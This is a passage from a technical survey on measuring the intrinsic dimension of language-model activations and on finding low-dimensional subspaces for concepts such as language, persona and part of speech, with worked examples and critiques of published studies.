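The curve (t, t², t³) from the earlier example has intrinsic dimension one. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of the point at t = 1 in a sample are at t = 1.01, 0.98, 1.03, 0.96 and 1.05. Their distances from it are 0.038, 0.074, 0.115, 0.145 and 0.195. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other four and taking logarithms gives 1.64, 0.97, 0.53 and 0.29, which sum to 3.43, so the estimate is 4/3.43, or 1.17. On a surface, distance grows as the square root of the number of neighbours within it. Replacing each distance above with its square root, to imitate a surface, halves the logarithms and doubles the estimate to 2.33.

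An estimate from five neighbours is noisy, so researchers combine the estimates from all the points, often by averaging their reciprocals and inverting the result. TwoNN, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this with only the two nearest neighbours. If μᵢ is the ratio T₂/T₁ at point i, the estimate from n points is

D̂ = n / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μₙ).

Using the smallest possible neighbourhoods makes TwoNN less sensitive to curvature and uneven density, but more sensitive to noise. GRIDE, published by Francesco Denti and colleagues in 2022, lets the researcher choose the scale. It uses the ratio μ of the distances to neighbours 2j and j, which has the probability density

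f(μ) = D(μ^D − 1)^(j−1) / [B(j, j) μ^(D(2j−1)+1)],

where B is the beta function. The estimate is the D that makes the observed ratios most probable. With j = 1 the formula reduces to TwoNN's. Going from j neighbours to 2j doubles the count, so the ratio is typically about 2^(1/D). That is 2 on a line and 1.41 on a surface, but only 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. High estimates therefore depend on tiny differences between distances.

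Nearest-neighbour estimates also suffer because points in a high-dimensional set have no close neighbours. Among 10,000 points spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the one nearest the centre is typically 62% of the way to the edge. In 100 dimensions it is 91% of the way. Neighbourhoods this large extend past the edge of the data for most points, so the number of neighbours within distance r grows more slowly than r^D and the estimate comes out too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested MLE and TwoNN on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found this bias in both. The bias grew drastically with the true dimension. Researchers therefore often call their estimates lower bounds.

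### Estimates that rise and fall across layers

Alessio Ansuini and colleagues found in 2019 that the estimated dimension of activations in image classifiers rises through the early layers and falls through the later ones. Networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer also tended to classify new images more accurately.

The best-known such study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). It covers five models of width 4,096, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The researchers took 20-token sequences from three collections of text, recorded the residual stream at the last token, and ran GRIDE on 10,000 sequences at a time. They varied the scale and looked for a range over which the estimate barely changed, which was usually around the 32nd and 64th neighbours.

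The estimates were on the order of ten in every model. In four of the five, they peaked between layers 6 and 20 of 32, and in the fifth, OPT, between layers 17 and 23. A second, usually smaller peak appeared near the end. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the texts, the middle-layer estimates were much lower. The peak was absent at the start of training and grew during training, so it isn't a product of the architecture alone.

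Cheng and colleagues then trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Around the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering the length of the input and better at detecting swapped words or implausible orders of events. Accuracy on these more abstract tasks levelled off during the peak, as it did for sentiment and toxicity. Models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between where the peak began and the prediction error. That correlation comes from only 15 data points, from five models on three text collections each.

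Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, reports similar profiles for six smaller models. These are the highest estimates in any layer after the embedding:

| Model | Width d | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| OPT 125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 |
| OPT 1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 |
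| Pythia 1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

The TwoNN peaks all lie between 19 and 22, even though the models' widths differ almost threefold. Mabrok takes this as evidence that the activations occupy a smooth set with 1% to 3% of the available dimensions. But the MLE peaks for the same vectors are 20% to 39% higher, and each estimate uses only about 1,800 vectors. Samples that small would make the estimates too low if the true dimension were much higher. Since all six models had samples of about the same size, this underestimation may also partly explain why their peaks are so similar.

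The shape of the profile depends on which activations a researcher measures. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) reports dimension estimates for 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 37, for widths of 768 to 4,096. Those for the outputs of MLP blocks had a clear hump, while those for the residual stream changed more smoothly. Joshi and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to the residual stream at every layer to see where the right answer emerged. Accuracy often rose just after the hump, though they describe this as a correlation, not evidence of a cause.

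### Can the dimension really rise?

Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rise in the early layers cannot be a rise in intrinsic dimension. They define dimension at a point x through the probability P(r) that a random activation vector lies within distance r of x:

dimension at x = the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to zero.

On a smooth D-dimensional set, P(r) is about c × r^D for some constant c, and the limit is D. TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE all estimate this limit.

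A function is Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor L. Suppose a layer is Lipschitz and sends x to y. Every vector within r/L of x then ends up within r of y, so the probability within r of y is at least c × (r/L)^D. That probability can't shrink faster than r^D, so the dimension at y is at most D. For example, a Lipschitz layer can't turn a line into a surface, though it can flatten a surface into a line. Matrix multiplication, ReLU, pooling and the usual normalization steps are all Lipschitz, so the dimension should never rise from one layer to the next.

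Self-attention complicates the argument because its standard form multiplies its inputs together. Its outputs can therefore change faster as the inputs grow, so no single L covers all possible inputs. Schulte and Rügamer acknowledge this in an appendix and restrict the theorem to bounded inputs. The restriction is mild, because a trained model's activations on prompts of limited length are bounded.

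The other, more serious complication is that the theorem assumes each layer's vector is a function of the vector before it, but attention also brings in information from other tokens. Two prompts of the same length that end in the same word have identical last-token vectors at the start and different ones later. The dimension of the last-token vectors can therefore rise, even though the dimension of all the tokens' vectors together cannot. The theorem doesn't directly apply to the language-model experiments, both theirs and those of Cheng and colleagues, because they use last tokens. It also doesn't directly apply to their vision transformers, where they measured a summary token that starts out the same for every image. It does directly apply to the older image classifiers, where they compared entire layers.

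For text, they have a separate argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. A vocabulary is finite and every prompt has a finite length, so all possible prompts can be put in a numbered list, and so can the activation vectors they produce. Each vector that can occur has a fixed positive probability, and P(r) never falls below it however small r becomes. The limit is therefore zero, so by this definition the activations of a language model have intrinsic dimension zero at every layer, including the last-token vectors.

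The proof is correct, but it concerns the limit of zero radius, where no estimator works. A circle made of a million separate dots has dimension zero in that limit because a small enough ball contains only one dot. At any radius well above the gap between dots and well below the size of the circle, doubling the radius doubles the number of dots in the ball, so it is reasonable to call the circle one-dimensional. A researcher who compares 10,000 prompts is asking about distances between different prompts, which the zero-radius limit doesn't describe.

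Even a Lipschitz layer can raise the dimension measured at a finite scale. A ribbon one metre long and one millimetre wide looks like a line at a scale of one centimetre. A layer that stretches its width by a factor of 1,000 turns it into a square, which looks two-dimensional at the same scale. The measured rise can be a real change in the arrangement of the activations, even though the intrinsic dimension, which mathematicians define in the limit of zero radius, is two both before and after.

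### Spread of variance as an explanation

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the rise in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moves their ratios closer to 1 and so raises the estimated dimension. For example, if a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 10 and 11, the estimate is 10.5. If both distances grow by 10, to 20 and 21, the estimate rises to 20.5.

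Layer width can't explain this, because it is constant within each model. The average cosine between vectors also barely changed. The vectors did get longer from layer to layer, in step with the distances, but lengthening every vector by the same factor would not change the ratios, so the expansion must be uneven.

The entropy of the variance spectrum (the logarithm of the effective rank computed from variances) matched the estimates much better. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same resemblance in image classifiers and vision transformers. They therefore suggest that the estimates indicate how widely variance is spread over linear directions. Their evidence is that the curves have similar shapes. They don't report a correlation coefficient or an experiment that changes one quantity and measures the other. The explanation does fit the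 ribbon, where stretching the narrow direction raises both the entropy and the apparent dimension.

A low estimate of dimension isn't necessarily evidence of a curved set. A Gaussian cloud in 4,096 dimensions whose i-th variance is 1/i has full rank and no curvature, but with 10,000 samples TwoNN would return roughly 90. The weaker directions contribute so little to the distances between points that they hardly affect the estimate. Researchers can allow for this effect by drawing random Gaussian vectors with the same spectrum as the activations and running the same estimator on both.

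Published estimates for language models are mostly well below 90, even though the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has a higher effective rank than this cloud (88% of its dimensions, compared with 77%). The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that the activations have some structure that the spectrum doesn't show. That structure could be curvature, but sparse sums, such as the points on the three coordinate axes, also give low estimates. Clusters, which language models are known to have, can lower the estimate too.

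### The effect of vocabulary

A language model's vectors for one word in different contexts tend to lie closer to each other than to the vectors for other words. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, examined how this affects estimates of dimension. They assembled 11 sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each passage ending in a noun. The number of different nouns in a set ranged from 1 to 10,000. They ran GRIDE on the last-token vectors of Qwen3 8B, varying the farther neighbour, number k, from the 16th to the 512th.

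If N passages contain n different nouns equally often, each noun has N/n passages. When that number is larger than k, all k neighbours of a vector can be the same noun in other contexts. The estimate then describes how one word's vectors vary with context. When N/n is smaller, at least some neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate begins to describe how different words are arranged. The switch therefore begins at

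n = N/k

different words. With 10,000 passages and k = 64, that is about 156 words. The nearer of GRIDE's two neighbours, the 32nd, must also be a different word once there are twice as many, or about 313, which completes the switch.

The measurements followed this rule closely. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimate against k divided by the number of passages per noun, the curves for all six scales nearly coincided, with no fitted parameters. The rule also held for MLE, for seven other models and for a mixture of word classes. In the early and middle layers, almost all of a point's nearest neighbours came from the same word. By the last layers, this share fell to 20–40% in the sets with many nouns, still far above chance.

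When nearest neighbours were mostly the same word, sets with fewer nouns had higher dimension estimates, probably because each noun had more passages and so filled out its own cluster better. When neighbours were mostly different words, the estimates rose with the number of nouns, up to a ceiling.

The number of words in a sample, and of passages per word, can change which word class appears to have the higher dimension. In one comparison with k = 128, nouns had a clearly higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. But the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. A preposition had about 230 passages on average, enough to fill a neighbourhood, while a noun had about four. The comparison was therefore largely between variation across uses of the same preposition and variation across different nouns. When Osman and colleagues matched the two classes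 at 25 words with 400 passages each, prepositions had the higher dimension.

Estimates from ordinary text are harder to interpret than estimates from these balanced sets because some words are far more frequent than others. If "the" ends 5% of 10,000 sequences, each of those 500 vectors can have 64 nearest neighbours that all end in "the", while the 64 nearest neighbours of a rare word's vector must include some that end in other words. A single estimate for the layer mixes the two cases.

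The peak in the middle layers appeared on both sides of the switch, so vocabulary doesn't explain it. But close to the switch, a second, sharper peak appeared in the last layers. Osman and colleagues consider this one an artefact of same-word clusters loosening in those layers. The late peak that Cheng and colleagues found might have a similar cause.

### The effect of spacing

All three estimators assume that points lie at random on the set. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, give an example where the estimators fail because this assumption is false. They placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring. A helix has dimension one, but MLE gave a different value and TwoNN's estimate diverged towards infinity as they added points.

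The formula for TwoNN shows why. Each interior point in an evenly spaced row has one neighbour on each side at the same distance, so T₂/T₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Only the two end points, whose nearest neighbours are one and two steps away, contribute to the sum. For 200 evenly spaced points on a nearly straight curve, the estimate is about 200/(2 log 2), or 144, and doubling the number of points doubles the estimate.

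Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If a vector's nearest neighbour is 1,000 times closer than its second nearest, the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances is 6.9. The average in a 20-dimensional set is 0.05, so this one vector adds as much to the sum as 138 ordinary ones and lowers the estimate. Repeated phrases in a collection of text could easily produce such pairs. Removing duplicates, taking few tokens from each text, and using GRIDE at larger scales all reduce the risk.

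Mordacq and colleagues prefer an estimator based on the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. In D dimensions, the tree's total length for n points grows as n^((D−1)/D). Along a curve such as the helix, the length stays about the same however many points one adds, so the exponent is zero and the method correctly gives D = 1.

They also found that, across 33 image models trained without labels, those with a lower estimated dimension tended to let a linear classifier reach higher accuracy, with a rank correlation of about −0.8. The result doesn't hold reliably for language models. Joshi and colleagues found only a weak relation between accuracy and the estimate at the last layer, and the relation disappeared when they left out the models that did no better than the baseline.

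### A number without directions

An estimate of 20 means that, at the chosen scale and for the chosen sample, the number of neighbours grows with distance roughly as it would in a 20-dimensional set. Researchers can reasonably compare two such estimates if both use the same estimator, number of samples, scale and mix of words. An estimate of 20 doesn't imply that 20 linear directions would hold the activations, as the spectra of the residual stream show.

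Nearest-neighbour estimators also do not provide a basis. PCA finds directions and then counts them, while TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE use only the distances between points, which stay the same when the whole cloud rotates. These estimators therefore do not identify any directions to project onto or intervene on.

Even if a researcher finds the local directions by another method, they may not apply elsewhere on the set. On the curve (t, t², t³), the tangent direction at t = 0 is (1, 0, 0). At t = 1 it is (1, 2, 3), which is 74 degrees away. Moving an activation vector along the first direction would soon take it off the curve. A curved set needs a different small basis in each region, and Shafran and colleagues try to supply these bases with local factor models. An estimate of intrinsic dimension could help to choose how many directions to use in each region, but fitting those directions requires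 enough activation vectors from every region.

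## Subspaces that carry one concept or task

Nearest-neighbour estimators estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy, but they don't identify the directions. Testing whether a subspace carries a particular concept requires directions, but only for one property chosen in advance, such as the language of a text or the part of speech of a word. Labels for that property can guide the search. The subspaces found this way usually have between one and a few tens of dimensions. Some of these counts reflect the network, while others follow from the number of classes the researcher chose to compare.

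### Four supervised estimators

The simplest supervised estimator is the difference of class means. For example, a politeness direction is the mean activation vector of polite texts minus that of rude texts. With C classes, one subtracts the overall mean from each class mean and runs PCA on the results, which gives at most C − 1 directions. Averaging over many texts cancels variation unrelated to the classes, but not accidental differences between them. If the polite texts are also longer, the direction partly encodes length.

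Matched inputs reduce this problem. The researcher prepares several versions of each text that differ only in the concept, subtracts the versions' average activation from the activation of each, and runs PCA on the differences. Anything the versions share, such as their topic, largely cancels. This method can find more than C − 1 directions, because changing the concept may shift the activation vector differently in different texts.

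A rank-capped probe is a classifier that multiplies each d-dimensional activation vector by a k × d matrix and uses only the resulting k numbers. Training adjusts the matrix and the classifier together. The researcher lowers k until accuracy falls by more than a chosen tolerance, and reports the smallest k that keeps the drop within that tolerance.

Reduced-rank regression can be used when each target is a list of numbers, such as recordings from many electrodes. Let the rows of X be activation vectors and the rows of Y be the matching recordings.

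1. Fit a linear regression from X to Y. This gives a coefficient matrix W and predictions XW.
2. Compute the SVD of XW and keep the top k right singular vectors, Vₖ. These are the main patterns across electrodes in the predicted activity.
3. Compute WVₖ. Its k columns are directions in activation space, and their span is the estimated subspace.

For ordinary least squares, no other rank-k linear prediction fits the data better than XWVₖVₖᵀ. The squared error of any linear prediction XB is the squared error of the full regression XW plus the squared distance between XW and XB. Only that distance depends on B, so the best rank-k prediction is the rank-k matrix closest to XW, which is XWVₖVₖᵀ by the Eckart-Young theorem.

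PCA on the activations ignores the targets. Suppose one direction has variance 100 but is unrelated to the recordings, and another has variance 1 but determines them. PCA ranks the first direction higher, while reduced-rank regression needs only the second.

### Grammar in a handful of dimensions

Hernandez and Andreas (2021) ran an early test of the concept claim in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*. They trained rank-capped probes on ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, to predict a word's part of speech (45 tags), the grammatical relation between two words (45 types), and which word another word depends on. They allowed accuracy to drop by up to five percentage points. As a control, they gave words arbitrary labels of the same format, and repeated the tests on a BERT with random, untrained weights. The table shows the accuracy and number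 of dimensions at BERT's first layer, where d = 768.

| Task | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Real labels, untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84%, 5 dimensions | 80%, 128 dimensions | 72%, 14 dimensions |
| Type of relation | 88%, 6 dimensions | 43%, 256 dimensions | 12%, 3 dimensions |
| Which word it depends on | 71%, 17 dimensions | 80%, 9 dimensions | 50%, 15 dimensions |

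In the top two rows, real labels need far fewer dimensions than arbitrary ones, so the small counts aren't simply a result of using a flexible classifier. The bottom row is an exception, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that its control, which has only three distinct labels, was too easy. In the untrained network, three dimensions were enough for the type of relation only because the probe had learned almost nothing, so a count needs to be reported with the probe's accuracy.

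A linear classifier can separate each of 45 classes from the rest in only two dimensions if the classes are arranged around a circle. The count of five dimensions for the 45 tags therefore measures how few dimensions a classifier needs to read the labels, and the tags may differ in more dimensions than that. The count also doesn't show whether the other 763 dimensions carry the same information.

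Hernandez and Andreas also checked whether BERT uses the subspaces. They found four dimensions that distinguish kinds of noun and three that distinguish kinds of verb, then removed one set at a time from the final layer while BERT filled in a missing word. Removing the noun dimensions made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but barely affected its choice between "is" and "are". Removing the verb dimensions did the reverse. BERT still gave nouns a total probability of 0.82 where a noun belonged, down from 0.85.

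This is good evidence that BERT's output depends on those few directions. However, the experiment used three sets of only 13 sentences, each in four variants. It also edited the last layer, so it doesn't show what earlier layers use. The directions don't line up with individual neurons either. The part-of-speech probe needed more than half of BERT's coordinates when it was restricted to a subset of them.

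### When the design sets the rank

The mean activations of eleven languages, once centred, span at most ten dimensions in any network, so ten principal components always explain all the variance between them. A report that eleven languages "occupy ten dimensions" therefore reflects only the number of languages compared. If every language had its own random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, the centred means of eleven languages would span ten dimensions, and those of 1,000 languages would span 999.

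The same limit applies to any small set of vectors. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) extracts one vector for each of the Big Five personality traits and reports that three principal components explain over 90% of their variance, which it presents as evidence of a low-dimensional personality subspace. Five centred vectors span at most four dimensions, so three components would explain 75% of the variance even if the original vectors were perpendicular and equally long. The vectors do overlap somewhat, but the result is weak evidence of how many dimensions personality takes up in the model.

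*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) similarly finds an effective rank between 1.85 and 3.74 for eight vectors that represent styles of reasoning. The maximum possible rank is eight, so these vectors overlap a good deal. Vectors for more styles might still add new directions.

Larger collections of vectors are more informative. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three chat models to play 275 roles, such as a pirate or a consultant, and collected up to 1,200 answers per role. They averaged the residual stream over each role's answers, separately for answers that fully adopted the role and those that only partly did. This gave 377 to 463 vectors per model, and so at most 376 to 462 components. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that four of these components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed eight and Llama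 3.3 70B needed 19.

The ceiling can't explain numbers that low. Even a 1/i spectrum with 376 variances would need 53 components to reach 70%, so the variance of the role vectors is much more concentrated. The choice of roles could still explain part of this concentration, since a language model helped write the list and may have proposed variations on a few themes. Lu and colleagues suggest that the low dimension means they have captured important parts of persona space, but a narrow list would also produce a low dimension.

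The leading component has better support than the count. In all three models, it runs from fantastical characters to roles like those of an ordinary AI assistant. Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus the average over fully adopted roles. In the middle layer, its cosine with the leading component was above 0.71. They then intervened with a floor τ on the position h·v of each activation vector h along the axis v:

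h → h + v × max(τ − h·v, 0).

Applying this over several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. The layers and the floor were chosen using the same tests, so the effect may be somewhat inflated.

Some trait directions are less effective. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions for the Big Five traits detect personality well, but that their effect on the output depends heavily on context and that explicit instructions in the prompt override them. One possible explanation in the paper is that each trait occupies a small subspace instead of a line.

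### Ruling out the trivial explanations

Randomly assigned labels also produce a difference of means. Suppose activations are pure noise with variance 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and a researcher splits 200 of them at random into two classes of 100. The squared distance between the two averages is then about 2 × 4,096/100, or 82. The two classes appear to lie about nine standard deviations apart along the line joining their averages, but this separation disappears on fresh data. Any estimate of a concept subspace therefore needs a test on new inputs, and running the whole procedure on shuffled labels shows how much separation to expect from chance.

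Researchers can add classes to test whether the subspace's dimension stops rising. If it keeps rising with the number of languages or roles, the original dimension reflected the experiment's design. Holding out whole classes is a stricter test. A researcher can estimate a language subspace from ten languages, then measure how much of an eleventh language's offset from their average lies inside it. The subspace will capture most of the offset if languages differ along a few shared axes, but little more than a random subspace would if every language has its own independent direction.

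A random subspace is a weak baseline because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares an eight-dimensional subspace for a reckless persona with another for writing style, in a model with d = 5,120. Their overlap (the average squared cosine of the principal angles) was 0.182, over a hundred times the 0.0016 expected for random subspaces. To test whether persona and style were still distinct, the paper pooled the four subspaces used to estimate each one and shuffled their labels. The real labels gave about the lowest overlap of any split, which is consistent with persona and style being different. But eight subspaces can be split into two labelled groups of four in only 70 ways, so the test can't give a p-value below about 1 in 70.

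A researcher can also look for the concept in what remains after removing the subspace. Iterative nullspace projection does this repeatedly by training a linear probe, removing the directions the probe uses, and training another on the remainder. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) applies this method to personas and uses linear and nonlinear probes to check held-out examples for leftover persona information.

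### Language is spread more widely than ten dimensions

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied several of these checks to language. They took 7,500 mathematics problems in English and ten machine-translated languages, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. At each layer they estimated four kinds of subspace:

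- The mean-based subspace comes from the eleven language means, so it has at most ten dimensions.
- The within-problem subspace comes from matched inputs. For each problem, they subtracted the average over its translations, scaled each remainder to length 1, and ran PCA.
- Plain PCA used the scaled activations without language labels or matching.
- A random subspace served as a baseline.

They then took the difference between two translations of the same problem and measured what share of its squared length lay inside each subspace. On 250 different problems, in the middle layers where the share was lowest, ten mean-based dimensions captured 24% to 45%, depending on the model, and ten within-problem dimensions captured 30% to 46%. More than half of the change caused by translation therefore lay outside each subspace. Plain PCA captured more than the mean-based method in two of the four models,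 which means much of the captured share came from choosing directions of large variance.

The within-problem method can find more than ten dimensions. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, on held-out problems from the original collection, the share captured rose from 48% with ten dimensions to 57% with 20 and 74% with 100. A random 100-dimensional subspace captured 2.8%.

Punglia and colleagues next removed each subspace and used two kinds of linear probe to try to identify the language from what was left. They trained the frozen probe on the original activations and tested it on the edited ones, while the retrained probe was trained on the edited ones. The table gives the frozen probe's accuracy after ten dimensions were removed. Guessing would be about 9% accurate.

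| Model | Mean-based | Within-problem | Plain PCA | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1 9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

Retrained probes still identified the language at least 99.7% of the time in every condition, even after the removal of 100 dimensions. Removing the plain PCA subspace also hurt the frozen probe just as much as removing the language subspace. The frozen probe and the random baseline alone would probably have led a researcher to conclude that ten dimensions hold most of the language information in three of the models.

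The result probably depended on using different problems for the probes than for finding the subspace. Removing all ten mean-based dimensions makes the eleven language means coincide on the problems used to find the subspace. Nora Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that when class means coincide, no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. The removal would therefore have looked complete on those problems. On the problems used for the probes, small differences between the means evidently remained.

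Earlier work by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues suggested that weakening the language component in the middle layers and strengthening it near the output improves mathematical reasoning in many languages. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of this edit on Qwen2.5 7B and also checked whether the model answered in the language of the question. The table gives the unedited model and the versions with the best accuracy and the best joint score.

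| Edit | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten dimensions, half the standard strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| One dimension, standard strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit with the best accuracy made the model switch languages in a fifth of its answers. Giving the model worked examples in English, without editing its activations, led to a similar trade-off. Accuracy on nine other languages rose by 1.8 points, but the share of answers in the right language fell by 65 points. Only the one-dimensional edit clearly improved accuracy and the share of answers in the right language together, and Punglia and colleagues note that they selected it on the same 250 problems they used to evaluate it.

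The number of language dimensions depends on what they are needed for. One dimension was enough for the most useful edit, ten hold all the differences between the average activations of eleven languages, and 100 still don't contain everything that identifies a language.

### The part of an embedding that predicts brain activity

In *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, Paris and Finn (2026) used reduced-rank regression to find which directions in a language model's activations predict the brain activity of people listening to speech. The data were electrode recordings from people who heard a podcast or watched a film, and brain scans of people who heard stories. The models included GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and an untrained GPT-2. For each model and layer, they looked for the smallest rank that gave at least 99% of the best prediction accuracy, for both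 well-predicted and poorly predicted recording sites.

That rank was 1% to 3% of the model's dimensions and averaged 20 for the podcast. PCA typically needed hundreds of dimensions to do as well. The number of targets did not cap the rank low enough to explain the difference, since the podcast data alone had 1,200 usable electrodes, each at several time lags.

In a version of the held-out-class test, Paris and Finn estimated a subspace from all participants but one, then fitted only the map from that subspace to the remaining person's brain activity. Tens of dimensions were again enough. The subspaces transferred less well between datasets, though still better than those found with PCA, and transfer was worst between datasets whose text embeddings varied along the most different directions.

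The reason for the limited rank is less clear. Recordings of human brains are noisy, and regression can't recover a direction whose effect is too weak to detect above the noise, so better instruments might reveal more directions. Alternatively, the models may lack some of what the brain represents. Paris and Finn leave this question open. Their results also cover the untrained GPT-2, which suggests that the low rank comes at least partly from the recordings or the regression, not only from what models learn from text.

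The subspace also contains features that predict brain activity without causing it. A word's loudness was easier to predict from this subspace than from a PCA subspace of the same size, even though the models received only a transcript. Some properties of the text must vary with loudness, and regression keeps them because they help predict how the brain responds to sound.

### Scaling directions instead of cutting them off

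Each of these methods requires choosing k, the number of dimensions to keep. If the persona subspace has ten dimensions, the tenth component is kept in full and the eleventh is dropped, even if their variances are nearly equal. A conceptor replaces this sharp cutoff with a gradual one by weighting each component according to its variance. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applied them to language models.

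A conceptor is a d × d matrix C that minimizes

average of ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻² × (sum of the squared entries of C)

over activation vectors x that represent the concept. The first term favours leaving the vectors unchanged, and the other favours shrinking everything. The solution treats each principal direction separately. If the vectors have an average squared strength of σ along a direction, scaling that direction by γ costs (1 − γ)²σ + γ²/α², which is smallest at

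γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²).

The aperture α sets where the transition happens. With α = 10, directions with σ = 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 keep 99%, 50% and 1% of their strength. For centred data, σ is the variance along that direction. One could give a model the persona of another text without changing the topic by computing C from centred role vectors and replacing h with h + C(g − h), where g is an activation vector from the other text.

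Conceptors can also be combined with Boolean operations. NOT is I − C, which keeps what C removes. AND is (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹, which keeps a direction only if both conceptors do. If both scale a shared direction by 0.9, AND scales it by 0.82, but if one scales it by 0.9 and the other by 0.1, AND scales it by 0.10.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, computed conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression, using 100 pairs of contrasting sentences for each. In two Gemma 2 models, they replaced each activation x with a scaled version of Cx, or with a blend of the two. They counted steering as successful when a classifier rated the output as more typical of the concept than the original output. On 500 new prompts, conceptors succeeded 68% and 72% of the time for sentiment, compared with 56% and 61% for the better of two methods that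 add a single vector. For the other two concepts, the advantage was 2 to 9 points. Blending produced rambling, repetitive text in 13% of the settings tested, compared with 30% and 58% for the single-vector methods. Full replacement steered more strongly than blending but produced such text in 38% of settings.

The number of sentences still limits the dimension count when the cutoff is soft. The sum of all the γ's is a soft count of dimensions, and with 200 sentences it can't exceed 200. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report values between 188.7 and 198.3, so at their aperture the conceptor keeps nearly every direction that the sentences span, including those that reflect only the wording of a few sentences. They interpret the order of the counts (sentiment lowest, depression highest) as a sign of how complex the concepts are, but in each model the three counts differ by less than 3% and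 lie just below the limit. A smaller aperture or more sentences would test this interpretation properly.

### How small subspaces can fill the space

Small concept subspaces can together fill the whole space, as in the earlier example of 1,000 concepts with one axis each. The persona results are compatible with this, since the components of persona space account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues expect much of the rest to reflect content and syntax.

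Evidence from single concepts could support the flat-subspace claim only if the subspaces of different concepts largely coincided. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared the top ten directions for sentiment with the top ten for political leaning and found an overlap of only about 0.19, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1. They didn't centre the activations, so a shared average vector could account for about 0.10 of that. With so little overlap, adding the political directions to the sentiment ones contributes roughly eight new dimensions out of ten. Repeating the calculation for hundreds of concepts would show whether the total number of dimensions levels off well below d or keeps growing until it fills the space.

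## Whether the directions of largest variance are the ones the network uses

PCA keeps the directions in which activations vary most and discards the rest. This makes sense for an antenna array, because white noise hides any signal much weaker than the noise. A trained network has no such noise. If we run it twice on the same text, it computes the same activation vectors, apart from rounding error. Interference between overlapping features can still obscure a weak signal, but in principle a later layer can use larger weights to read a direction with variance 0.01 as well as one with variance 100.

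Suppose a layer has two coordinates, x and z, which vary independently around zero with variances 100 and 1. The next layer computes y = 0.1x + 5z, and the network outputs "yes" if y is positive. The first principal component is the x axis, which accounts for 99% of the variance. But x contributes only 0.1² × 100 = 1 to the variance of y, while z contributes 5² × 1 = 25. If both coordinates are Gaussian, setting z to zero leaves the output unchanged only 56% of the time, compared with 94% for setting x to zero.

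The variances also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the earlier layer made z a tenth as large and the next layer multiplied it by 50 instead of 5, y would stay the same, but the variance of z would fall from 1 to 0.01.

Training ties variance to use to some extent. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. If one weight, u, writes a feature and another, w, reads it, the feature's effect depends on the product uw. For a given product, the penalty u² + w² is smallest when the two weights have equal magnitude. Features with large effects therefore tend to get a large u, and so a large variance. Many weights write and read each real feature, so this is only a tendency.

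### Coordinates with enormous values

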